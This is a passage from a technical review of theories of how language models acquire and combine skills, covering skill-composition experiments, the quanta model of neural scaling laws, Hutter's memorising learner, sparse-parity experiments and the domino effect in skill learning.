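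GPT-4 had both written the training texts and graded the results, so its grades might have been biased towards its own style. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus, a model from a different company, and the gain appeared with both graders. On sets of three skills from the full list, fine-tuning on texts combining up to three skills raised LLaMA's success rate from 7% to 57% under Claude's grading and from 2% to 33% under GPT-4's. After fine-tuning on single-skill texts only, the rate was 14% under Claude's grading.

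It is less clear what the models learned. Zhao and colleagues call it a "meta-skill" of combining, but the models may have learned only how to take this particular test, such as how to fit several skills into fewer sentences than skills. Single-skill texts cannot teach this, so the control does not rule it out. The ability also falls off quickly as the number of skills grows. After the full fine-tuning, LLaMA illustrated single held-out skills 96% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would succeed on sets of four 85% of the time, but it succeeded only 9% of the time. High costs limited the team to one run per setting.

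*Skill Neologisms* reports a more favourable result for separate training. It used Llama-3.2 3B, a newer small model, and two of the public skills that the model handled badly, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism. The model learned a new token for each skill in separate training runs. When the prompt contained both tokens, it wrote texts that displayed both skills with high accuracy, although it had never trained on the pair. The test covered only two skills and 50 questions, but it shows that joint practice is not always necessary. Perhaps a model that can already combine other skills only needs to learn the missing ones.

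### Chaining invented functions

Experiments with invented functions avoid several of these problems. Each answer is either right or wrong, the output of one step is the input of the next, and the researchers know the model has not seen the functions before. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025) wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by reordering or filtering their characters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as "func_16" so a model could not guess what each one did.

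Llama-3.1 8B first learned the functions one at a time. It generated worked answers with the definitions in its prompt, and the researchers then trained it on the correct answers with the definitions removed. In the second stage, it practised without definitions on problems that used only some of the functions, and the test problems used the others. Some versions practised by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to generate answers that earn a reward, here given only for a correct final string. Other versions used rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers.

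Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on chains of two and close to zero on longer chains. Reinforcement learning on chains of two brought accuracy to 64% on new chains of two, and raised it from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems reached only 15% on chains of two and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three.

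The test chains contained no function from the second stage, so the model could not have memorised how particular functions combine. It had learned something general about working through nested functions. Part of this carried over to Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that had learned the basic operations of Countdown, but had practised chaining only on strings, solved 35% of the problems at the third level of difficulty.

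Yuan and colleagues also address the common objection that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Other researchers had found that a model without reinforcement learning catches up with one trained with it if both get many attempts at each problem. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happens on problems the model could already solve before reinforcement learning. On their hardest chains, the model without reinforcement learning almost never succeeded even with many attempts, while the trained one did much better.

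However, Llama had already been trained on a lot of computer code, where nested functions are common. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned to chain new functions, but it doesn't show that chaining itself was new to the model. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, removed this doubt by training a transformer from scratch on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, so that they knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning, again with a reward only for the final answer, the model solved held-out problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on, but its gains then levelled off. This is better evidence that training can produce new combinations, though the task is much simpler than language.

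### When composition fails

In other experiments, models that learned each skill still failed to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills separately, then tested them on problems that required both. Accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69%, but in almost all cases the models did not generalize to the combined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on individual skills did not reliably improve composed tasks, although practice on composed tasks did improve the individual skills.

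Yuan and colleagues argue that *OMEGA* found little composition because its training did not reward composing. Their own models failed in the same way when trained only on single functions.

Researchers disagree about how much a model must already know about composing skills before reinforcement learning can help. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. If earlier supervised training had included chains of two, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five brought large gains. Without those examples it brought none, even though the model could solve each problem separately and was practising on chains. The paper describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model needed no worked examples of chains.

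A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Yuan and colleagues began with chains of two, and their model could already solve a few of those. A model that starts on chains of three to five may never produce a correct answer to reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Supervised practice on compositions brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half as much training. Reinforcement learning alone can therefore fail to teach composition to a model that is capable of learning it.

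Training on composed problems also helps when the problems are less artificial. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a value in the next. It trained models on pairs of problems and tested them on chains of three.

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
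| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These figures show a benefit for longer chains, but the cause is less certain than with invented functions. The study gives a second possible explanation. A model that gets the first part of a joined problem wrong will usually get the second part wrong too, so the joined problem indirectly checks the intermediate answer. Training on joined problems might then make the model better at solving each part, and so any chain, without teaching it anything specific to composition.

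The difficulty of a combination depends on how its parts fit together as well as on how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. The expression (9 + 3) × (7 − 2) is balanced, because each side contains one calculation. In 9 − (3 × (7 − 2)), all the remaining calculations are on the right. Reinforcement learning generalized to problems with more numbers and to tree shapes not seen in training. But the models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and trees that were heavy on the right stayed difficult even at the same depth. A theory that describes a combination only by the skills in it cannot predict these differences in difficulty.

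Models sometimes fail to combine skills even when tests show that they have each one separately. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) taught small models new operations on digits, then tested whether each model still had its original operations and could perform each new one on fresh inputs. These tests matter because a model could also fail at a combination if it had never properly learned one of the skills. The paper identified 27 pairs of skills for which a single call to the model, covering both operations, was at least 10 percentage points less accurate than two separate calls. The gap appeared for all 27 pairs in three of the four models and for 26 in the fourth.

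### What the tests mean for the random-graph theory

The positive results support the conclusion that models can handle new combinations, but they give little support to Arora and Goyal's derivation of it. Arora and Goyal derive competence from low loss on texts that mix skills at random, but none of these experiments measures whether ordinary text mixes skills that way, or whether errors on questions track excess entropy. Other theories lead to the same conclusion. Abedsoltan and colleagues, for example, explain success on new combinations without a skill graph, by a learner that identifies each operation once and reuses it.

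The failures do not refute the derivation either. The theorem concerns a model trained on texts that already combine skills, and its guarantee covers new texts of the same kind. A model that has practised skills only in isolation is outside its scope, and so is a test with much longer chains than any in training. If anything, the failures of isolated practice agree with Arora and Goyal's emphasis on mixing. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about their own positive result. They read the theory as limiting a model to the number of skills that its training texts contain, so success on four skills after practice with three goes beyond what it predicts. (Both of their models had read trillions or at least very large numbers of words before fine-tuning, and some of those texts surely required more than three skills.)

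*Skill-Mix* roughly tested one of the theory's predictions, that models become competent at common skills first. If they do, removing the 17 most common skills should make the test harder. When GPT-4 had to combine five skills, its score fell from 24% to 12%, but with two, three and four skills it rose by 3 or 4 percentage points. Neither change is strong evidence, because few combinations remained after the filtering.

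The theory's distinctive prediction is that the number of skills a model can combine doubles with every tenfold increase in parameters and data. None of these studies measures that rate. The closest comparison is between the three LLaMA-2 models, which shared training text and methods. *Skill-Mix* reports that their scores dropped off at two skills for the 7-billion-parameter model and at three for both the 13-billion and 70-billion ones. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore raised the limit from two skills to three, not four.

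This is not a contradiction, because the amount of training text stayed the same. With two trillion tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives an excess entropy of 0.33 nats for the smallest model and 0.23 for the largest. By Arora and Goyal's rule, the size of the combinations should grow by the same ratio, about 1.4, from two skills to 2.9. The match is very weak evidence for the rule, because a whole-number limit is consistent with many factors besides 1.4, and where scores "drop off" is a matter of judgement. On sets of three, the 70-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 13-billion one, 2% against 5%. Comparisons between model families are even less informative, since Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than LLaMA-2 70B.

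A proper test would need texts that require a known number of skills, and a series of models in which parameters and training text both grow tenfold at each step. It would also need a measure of competence that fits the theory. Arora and Goyal define competence on a pair of skills as the success rate on texts that require the pair along with other skills, where every text requires the same total number. Skill-Mix raises that total each time it adds a skill, so its scores would fall as k rises even for a model whose competence, in the theory's sense, was the same for combinations of every size. Because the doubling is a guaranteed minimum, only slower improvement, on texts that meet the theorem's assumptions, would count against the theorem.

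## Quanta: how discrete learning can add up to a smooth power law

Arora and Goyal take the scaling law as given, whereas Michaud and colleagues try to derive one from the quanta that a network learns. They define a quantum as an indivisible piece of computation inside a network, and took the name from Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. (The name has nothing to do with the engineering practice of quantization, which means storing a network's parameters at lower precision.)

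### The three premises

The first premise is that many prediction problems break down into discrete quanta, and that a network's loss depends only on which of them it has learned. The second is that well-trained networks learn the most useful quanta first. A larger network therefore learns the same quanta as a smaller one, plus some less useful ones, and its loss depends only on how many it has learned. The third is that how often a quantum is used follows a power law in its rank, with exponent −(α+1).

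Each of these premises could be false even if the other two are true. Networks might learn gradually, a larger network might learn different things from a smaller one, or the frequencies at which quanta are used might fall off exponentially.

A quantum's usefulness depends on how often it helps and how much it lowers the loss when it does. In the simplest version of the theory, every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions it helps, so networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. Each prediction in this version depends on at most one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, by analogy with traits such as cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene.

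### Adding up the jumps

Let p_r be the use frequency of the quantum of rank r. For the frequencies to add up to one, they must be

p_r = r^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of r^−(α+1) over all ranks. This sum is finite only if α is greater than zero. Zipf's law in its exact form corresponds to α = 0, so it cannot hold for an endless list of quanta.

Suppose that the loss on a prediction is b before the network learns the quantum it depends on, and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of a on the predictions they help and b on all the others. Its average loss is

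L_n = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, the sum of r^−(α+1) over all ranks above n is close to the area under the same curve, which is n^−α/α. This gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1))

The constant a is the loss that remains no matter how many quanta the network learns. The rest is the reducible loss, which is proportional to n^−α. For a language model, the reducible loss corresponds to the excess entropy. The table shows how much of the original reducible loss remains after the network learns the first n quanta, for two values of α.

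| Quanta learned | α = 0.4 | α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 78% |
| 100 | 13% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 30% |

When α is small, most of the loss comes from rare quanta, and there must be an enormous number of them. The curve looks smooth because the individual drops soon become tiny. Learning the quantum of rank n lowers the remaining reducible loss by a fraction of about α/n. For the thousandth quantum and α = 0.083, the drop is about 0.008%.

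Under the same theory, scores on a test of a particular ability can jump suddenly. If all the questions depend on one quantum, or on several with similar ranks, scores rise abruptly when the network learns those quanta. If the relevant quanta have widely spread ranks, scores improve gradually. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a new ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text.

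Michaud and colleagues also consider quanta that lower the loss by different amounts. Suppose a network without a given quantum gives the correct token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the text. The loss is then higher on rare tokens, so learning a rare quantum lowers the loss more on each token that depends on it. This multiplies n^−α by a term that grows with the logarithm of n. They describe the correction as small, but it matters when α is small. With α = 0.083, going from one million to ten million quanta would leave 89% of the reducible loss instead of 83%, as if α were about 0.05. The exact power law returns if learning a quantum always multiplies the probability of the correct token by the same factor.

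### From quanta to parameters, data and training steps

Researchers cannot set the number of quanta a network learns, n, so the theory needs to relate n to training resources. For network size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A network with N parameters can then hold a number of quanta proportional to N, and its reducible loss is proportional to N^−α.

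If α is 0.083, close to the exponents researchers have measured for language models, ten times as many parameters leave 10^−0.083, or about 83%, of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which uses the theory to argue that more expressive network designs scale better, drops the assumption of equal size and lets each quantum require a different number of parameters. If that number varies independently of rank, the exponent stays the same. If rarer quanta require more parameters, the exponent falls. For example, if the number required grows with the square root of the rank, the number of quanta that fit in N parameters is proportional to N^(2/3), and the exponent is two-thirds of α.

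For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_r examples of the quantum of rank r. The rarest quantum that the network can learn is the one for which D·p_n = τ, so

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) and reducible loss ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

The exponent for data is smaller than the one for parameters because each new quantum is rarer than the last. With α = 0.4, a network needs twice as many parameters to learn twice as many quanta, but 2.6 times as much data.

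This derivation applies when a network passes over a fixed training set many times. When it trains on each example only once, the number of training steps may limit how many quanta it learns. Rare quanta contribute less to the average update, so Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its use frequency. The quantum of rank n then takes n^(α+1) times as many steps as the first, and the exponent is again α/(α+1).

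| α | Exponent for parameters | Loss left after 10 times the parameters | Exponent for data and steps | Loss left after 10 times the data or steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 0.083 | 83% | 0.077 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.29 | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 32% |

("Loss" here means reducible loss.)

Each of these results assumes that only one resource is scarce. If that were true, a network whose training data limit the number of quanta would gain nothing from more parameters. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks do learn more from the same data, and that developers can use more of one resource to make up for less of the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory with a law in which parameters and data together determine how many quanta a network learns. Training on the same text again does not add new rare skills, so the benefit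 of a larger network depends on how much distinct text is available.

### Hutter's memorising learner

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) had already derived the same data exponent from a much simpler learner. Hutter wanted to explain why the exponents of large networks are so small. When a model has a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, its error usually falls as D^−1/2 or D^−1. Large networks improve more slowly, and Hutter conjectured that any explanation must involve data of unlimited complexity.

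In Hutter's model, every example has a single feature, such as a word, that fully determines its label. The learner stores each feature and its label in a table. It answers correctly if it has seen the feature before and makes an error if it has not. If the feature of rank r has probability p_r, the expected error after D examples is

Σ p_r · (1 − p_r)^D

Each term is the probability that the next example has a given feature, multiplied by the probability that none of the first D examples had it. The learner has probably seen most features that occur in more than one in D examples, and missed most of the rarer ones. This is the same cut-off as in the theory of quanta with τ = 1. If the probabilities are proportional to r^−(α+1), the error is therefore proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

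Other distributions give different curves. If there are m equally common features, the error is (1 − 1/m)^D, which falls exponentially. If the probabilities themselves fall exponentially with rank, the error is roughly proportional to 1/D, which falls much faster than in most experiments with networks. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a related case in which all the rules behind the data are equally common. A network learns them all after about the same amount of data, so its learning curve is S-shaped instead of following a power law.

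Hutter also tried the method on the first 20,469 words of a text file. The word frequencies were close to Zipf's law, and the memorising learner's error followed a power law reasonably well at first. The error later fell faster, because the file contains a finite number of different words and the learner eventually sees them all.

Raising the minimum number of examples from one to τ leaves the exponent unchanged, but the learner needs τ times as much data to reach the same loss. A higher minimum also makes learning depend less on chance. Raising the probability of learning a rare feature from 10% to 90% takes 22 times as much data with a minimum of one, but only about 30% more with a minimum of 100. A high minimum therefore makes each quantum appear more abruptly as the data grow, and keeps the order of learning closer to the order of frequency. Michaud and colleagues point out that it also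 makes the overall curve less noisy.

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning but believes it captures a true reason for the scaling laws. The model's main limitation is that its learner cannot generalize, so seeing one word does not help it with any other. A quantum, by contrast, can be a rule that works on inputs the network has never seen.

### A task made of 500 parity problems

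Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task out of parity problems to test whether networks can learn many such rules in the way the theory describes. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In a sparse parity problem, the answer is the parity of only a few of the bits. For example, if those bits are the 4th, 17th and 60th, with values 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0 whatever the other bits are.

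A network that sees 100 bits, three of which determine the parity, has to find the right three among 161,700 possible combinations. Finding only some of them does not help, because knowing two of the bits gives no information about the parity of all three. Memorising examples does not help either, since 100 bits can take more than 10^30 different values. These properties make sparse parity a natural choice for studying abrupt learning.

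The full task, called multitask sparse parity, combines 500 of these problems, each with its own set of three bits. Each input has 500 control bits followed by the 100 task bits, which are random. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position indicates the problem to solve. Michaud and colleagues made the frequency of the rth most common problem proportional to r^−1.4, so α was 0.4. The most common problem accounted for 35% of the examples, and the rarest for about one in 17,000.

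They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. To study network size and training time, they generated 20,000 new examples at each of 200,000 steps. To study the amount of data, they used a sufficiently wide network and fixed training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples, trained on each set many times, and recorded the result when the loss on new examples was lowest. The rarest problem was more likely than not to be missing from the smallest set, but appeared about 290 times in the largest.

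On each problem, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped sharply. The drops came at different times, and the average loss across problems fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The average loss fell in the same way as networks or training sets grew, and the networks learned more of the problems, approximately in order of frequency. The results were noisier for network size than for training set size, possibly because the random initial values of the parameters affected which problems a network learned.

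The sizes of the drops explain the smoothness. A network that guesses on a problem has a loss of one bit on that problem. Learning the most common problem therefore lowers the average loss by 0.35 bits, but learning the hundredth most common lowers it by only about 0.0005 bits.

The experiment shows that discrete learning can add up to an approximate power law in real neural networks, if the data have the right structure. Michaud and colleagues built in that structure by dividing the task into separate problems, labelling every example with the problem it belonged to, and setting the frequencies to follow a power law. The abrupt learning of each problem, and the learning of common problems first, came from the networks. The experiment does not show whether ordinary text has a similar structure. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns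 is discrete.

### Why the measured exponents differ from the predictions

Even on this task, the exponents did not match the theory exactly. With α = 0.4, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. Ten times as many steps left about 35% of the loss instead of the predicted 52%. The measured exponent for steps was higher than predicted at every α they tested.

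They attribute the gap to the networks learning rare problems faster than expected. The theory assumes that a problem one-tenth as common takes ten times as many steps to learn. In the experiment it took only about 6.5 times as many, because learning time was proportional to frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. However, using −0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only from 0.29 to 0.35, which accounts for less than half of the gap.

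Another likely cause is that the task has only 500 problems, while the derivation assumes an endless list. As a network approaches the end of the list, there is less loss left to remove than the power law implies. Going from 10 to 100 learned problems would cut the loss to about 40% of its earlier value with an endless list, but to 24% with 500 problems. This makes the curve steeper whether the scarce resource is parameters, data or steps.

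The results for data fit this explanation. The number of problems that networks learned grew approximately as D^(1/(α+1)), as predicted, but the loss fell faster than predicted when α was small. When α is small, rare problems account for more of the loss, so cutting off the list has a larger effect. Michaud and colleagues instead suspect that the cause was stopping each run when the loss on new examples was lowest, which sometimes ended training before the network had learned every problem it could.

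The exponent for parameters deviated differently. It was lower than α when α was small and higher when α was large. A short list of problems cannot explain the low values. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's size affects both how well it trains and how much it can hold.

### A model with an exact solution

In the theory of quanta, sudden learning is an assumption. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive it from how training changes a model's parameters. They use the same parity task, but replace the network with a much simpler model that has the correct rule for each problem built in.

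The model only has to learn how strongly to apply each rule. It represents this strength as the product of two adjustable numbers. Training changes each number at a rate proportional to the other number and to the remaining error. When both numbers are close to zero, each can grow only slowly. As one grows, it speeds up the growth of the other, until the error is nearly gone and both level off. The strength s, measured as a share of its target value, follows an S-shaped curve:

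s = 1 / (1 + (1/s₀ − 1) · exp(−2ηpT))

Here s₀ is the initial strength, p the frequency of the problem, T the training time, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The formula sets the target strength to 1. If the strength starts at a millionth of its target, it stays below 5% of the target for about 65% of the time it takes to reach 95%, so most of the visible progress happens in the last third of that time.

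Frequency and time enter this formula only as the product pT, so a problem half as common takes exactly twice as long to learn. Michaud and colleagues assumed this relationship for training steps. From it, Nam and colleagues prove the exponent α/(α+1) for training time. They prove the same exponent for data and the exponent α for parameters, along with the constants in front of the power laws and the conditions for each law to hold. The law for parameters, for instance, holds only if training is long enough for the model to learn the rarest problem it has room for.

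They add a law for computing, defined as the number of parameters multiplied by the training time. The best way to use a given amount of computing is to train just long enough to learn every problem that fits in the model. Training time must then grow as N^(α+1), and the loss falls as computing to the power −α/(α+2). With α = 0.083, ten times as much computing reduces the loss to 91% of its previous value. The number of parameters grows as computing to the power 0.48, and training time to the power 0.52. This is close to the equal growth that Nayak and Varshney derived from different assumptions.

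The power law does not depend on sudden learning, because the derivation for training time requires only that all problems have the same learning curve, stretched in time according to their frequency. If the model had one adjustable number per problem instead of a product of two, every strength would start to improve immediately, without a plateau, but the exponent would be the same. A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence that a network learns in discrete steps.

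The model learns many of its problems at overlapping times. Nam and colleagues describe "stage-like" training, in which the model finishes one problem before it makes any progress on the next. This requires a very small initial strength. With α = 0.4 and an initial strength of one millionth, only the two most common problems reach 95% before the next one reaches 5%. After that, the learning periods overlap more and more, though the power law still holds.

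### From the exact model to real networks

A real network has to discover the rules because they are not built in. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by adding one constant for each resource. They estimated the constants from networks trained on a single parity problem with 32 task bits. The networks learned about 22 times more slowly than the simple model, needed about 800 examples, and used about four hidden neurons for the problem.

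They then used these constants to predict how networks would learn five problems with α = 0.6. If a network needs 800 examples of a problem to learn it, it should learn the most common of the five from a training set of about 1,350 examples and the rarest from about 17,700. Without further fitting, the predictions captured when each problem emerged as training time, data or network width increased. A small transformer also learned five problems at times proportional to r^(α+1), as the model predicts.

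This last result differs from that of Michaud and colleagues, whose networks learned rare problems faster than the theory predicts. The training method may partly explain the difference. Michaud and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which scales each parameter's updates based on its recent gradients and so may partly compensate for a problem being rare. Nam and colleagues used plain gradient descent in their main experiments on training time.

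Some details of the predictions were wrong. The networks started to learn each problem at about the right time but took longer to finish, because several neurons contributed to each answer and learned at different speeds. With limited data, the networks learned more abruptly than predicted. The extended model predicts that a problem will reach 29% of its full strength with half the required examples, but real networks made less progress. Narrow networks sometimes learned a rare problem instead of a more common one, contrary to the order that the theory of quanta assumes.

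The proofs apply only to the simple model because they depend on each example belonging to exactly one problem, so that learning one problem has no effect on the others. A real network uses the same neurons for many problems, and the proofs do not show that it will learn them separately. Nam and colleagues speculate that frequent problems change the parameters so much faster than rare ones that the two interfere little, but they leave this for future work. Their model also cannot represent skills that interact in more complicated ways.

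## When skills build on other skills

The simplest form of the theory of quanta assumes that each prediction depends on at most one quantum and that quanta are independent. It therefore does not cover combinations of skills, which Arora and Goyal's theory addresses. An extension would have to specify how a network performs on a task that needs several quanta, and whether it must learn some quanta before others.

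### Tasks that need several quanta

Suppose a task needs five quanta, and a network fails it if any of them is missing. If networks learn quanta in order of use frequency, the task becomes solvable when the network learns the rarest of the five. For quanta of ranks 3, 12, 40, 150 and 900, the network fails until it has learned 900 quanta. A test of this one task shows a sudden jump, although the network learned the other four quanta much earlier.

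*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image-generating models, compares this condition to a logical AND. In its simple model, a learner has the same probability p of acquiring each ability at each step and never forgets one. After t steps, it has all n abilities with probability (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. If p is 1%, the learner has about a 50% chance of having a given ability after 69 steps, all of a given set of five after 204, and all of a given set of ten after 269. Going from five abilities to ten adds only about a third to the time because the learner works on all the abilities at once. However, quanta differ in frequency, so one rare quantum can delay a task much longer than several common ones.

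An average over many such tasks is smooth. Suppose each task draws five quanta independently, according to their use frequencies, and let c be the combined frequency of the quanta a network has learned. The network can then solve a fraction c^5 of the tasks. The table gives results for α = 0.5. Michaud and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it uses only their formula for the frequencies.

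| Quanta learned | Tasks needing one quantum | Tasks needing five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 26% |
| 100 | 92% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 96% |

Once a network has learned many quanta, it fails five-quantum tasks about five times as often as single-quantum tasks. Both failure rates fall as n^−α, where n is the number of quanta learned. But with α = 0.5, a network needs 25 times as many quanta to reach the same success rate on the five-quantum tasks. It solves 96% of single-quantum tasks with 400 quanta, and 96% of five-quantum tasks with 10,000.

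These figures are generous because a task can need the same quantum more than once, so the average task in the table needs only about 3.7 different quanta. The delay is also much longer when α is small. With α = 0.083, close to the exponents for language models, a network with a million quanta could solve only about a sixth of the five-quantum tasks.

Combinations lag behind single skills in this calculation because, unlike in Arora and Goyal's theory, a single quantum has a test of its own.

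Knowing only some of the component skills can also lower a network's loss, depending on how the task combines them. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 32 tasks that each joined two parities with the logical operation NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. A network that knows neither parity can still learn that the answer is 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives it a loss of 0.81 bits. A network that knows one parity is certain of the answer when that parity is 0 and has to guess when it is 1, so its loss is half a bit. In the example the paper highlights, the loss paused near half a bit, then fell sharply when the network learned the second parity. If the task had been to find the parity of the two parities, knowing only one would not have lowered the loss.

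### Learning the parts before the whole

So far, a network could learn each quantum independently of the others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built a task in which it cannot, called *compositional multitask sparse parity*. It extends the parity task from the previous section, in which control bits indicate which parity problem to solve, by allowing several control bits to be 1 at once. The answer is then the parity of all the bits in the chosen problems. They call an example atomic if it involves one problem and composite if it involves several.

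The main experiment had four atomic problems, each with its own four bits out of 64, and a composite of all four. To solve the composite directly, a network would have to find the right set of 16 bits among about 490 trillion. For each atomic problem, there are only 635,376 possible sets of four bits. A network that has solved all four atomic problems can get the composite answer by taking the parity of their results.

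Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained 40 networks on all five problems in equal proportion, and 27 learned the composite problem within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 networks they trained on the composite problem alone learned it within that limit, even though these networks saw five times as many examples of it.

In the first experiment, the networks learned the atomic problems before the composite one even though all five were equally common, so frequency alone does not explain the order. Difficulty could explain it, since four bits are easier to find than 16, but it could not explain why removing the atomic examples made the composite unlearnable in practice.

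The result also complicates the idea of use frequency. A network that solves the composite in stages uses all four atomic parities on every composite example. By that measure, each atomic parity had a use frequency of 100% in the second experiment, yet the networks never came to use them, because part of a parity gives no information about the whole. The order of learning depends on how often the network, in its present state, can learn a quantum from an example, which can be much less often than a finished network uses that quantum.

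A second hidden layer helped, as one would expect if networks compute the atomic answers in one layer and combine them in the next. With only one, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite, and they took longer. But even networks with one hidden layer did better than those trained on the composite alone, so broad training has some benefit beyond letting later layers build on earlier ones.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark warn that the task is fairly contrived and that many narrow systems don't need broad training. Other composite tasks may be easier to learn directly. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) reports that a LLaMA-type model gained no significant benefit from also practising the subtasks of an algorithmic problem, and suggests that the model learned each problem from scratch. The two findings are compatible, because practising subtasks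 is essential when the full task gives almost no training signal until they are learned, but may make little difference when a network can learn the full task directly or doesn't reuse what it learned from the subtasks.

A network can also get information about the parts of a task without separate examples of them. Minniti and colleagues trained transformers to write numbers in English words, using only 300 different numbers. The models made many mistakes on numbers with internal zeros, such as 3002, which were rare in training. They then wrote a program for the task, divided it into 20 dependent steps, and trained a second network to carry out those steps. When a transformer learned to match that network's intermediate results as well as the final words, its accuracy on numbers with internal zeros rose from 62% to 89%. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in the program,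 since the second network was already more accurate than an ordinary transformer.

### The domino effect

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call it the *domino effect* when one skill starts to improve rapidly just as another is completed. They attribute it to dependence between skills and to differences in the skills' frequency.

To show the effect of dependence, researchers trained a network on three equally common problems: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began to learn the third problem just after it had mastered the other two. To test whether the third problem came later only because it was harder, they replaced it with the parity of four unrelated bits. The network learned this new problem much later. Both versions use four bits, so the comparison is good evidence that the network made some use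 of the first two answers.

The second cause can make a network learn even unrelated skills in sequence. When one of two independent parity problems was ten times as common as the other, the network learned them one after the other, but the rare problem took only about twice as long. The theory of quanta assumes it would take ten times as long.

The optimiser explains this. It is the rule that turns the gradient (the direction in which the loss falls fastest) into a parameter update. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so if two skills involve separate directions in parameter space, each improves at its own pace, and the rare one improves slowly. Sign gradient descent uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. While the common skill is incomplete, it determines almost all the signs, so the rare skill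 makes little progress. Once the common skill is complete, the rare skill determines the signs and improves at full speed. The Adam optimiser, which Michaud and colleagues used in their parity experiments, behaves somewhere between the two.

*Physics of Skill Learning* describes this competition in three models of decreasing detail. The *geometry model* represents each skill as a direction in parameter space and simulates the optimiser. The *resource model* leaves out the parameters and treats the network's capacity to change as a resource that skills share. If u_i is the part of skill i still to be learned and p_i is its frequency, then

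du_i/dt = −η · p_i·u_i / (Σ p_j·u_j + N₀)

Here η sets the overall speed, and N₀ represents wasted capacity. A skill's share of the resource depends on how common the skill is and how much of it is left to learn, so the share falls to zero as the network finishes learning it. In the *domino model*, the simplest of the three, the network learns the skills strictly one after another and spends the same time on each.

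The network learns skills strictly one after another only if their frequencies are very unequal. The resource equation implies that u₂ = u₁^(p₂/p₁). When the network has learned 99% of the first skill, it has learned 37% of a skill one-tenth as common and 5% of one that is one-hundredth as common. Neighbouring skills far down a power law have almost equal frequencies, so the network learns them almost together. This agrees with the simulations in *Physics of Skill Learning*, where the domino effect was clear only for the first few skills and for steep power laws.

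Competition still changes the scaling law, even without a strict sequence. If no capacity is wasted, the rates of learning in the resource equation add up to the constant η, so the total amount learned and the number of skills learned both grow in proportion to training time. The table compares this with the theory of quanta.

| | Theory of quanta | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the skill of rank n | proportional to n^(α+1) | proportional to n |
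| Exponent for training steps | α/(α+1) | α |
| Reducible loss left after 10 times the steps, α = 0.4 | 52% | 40% |
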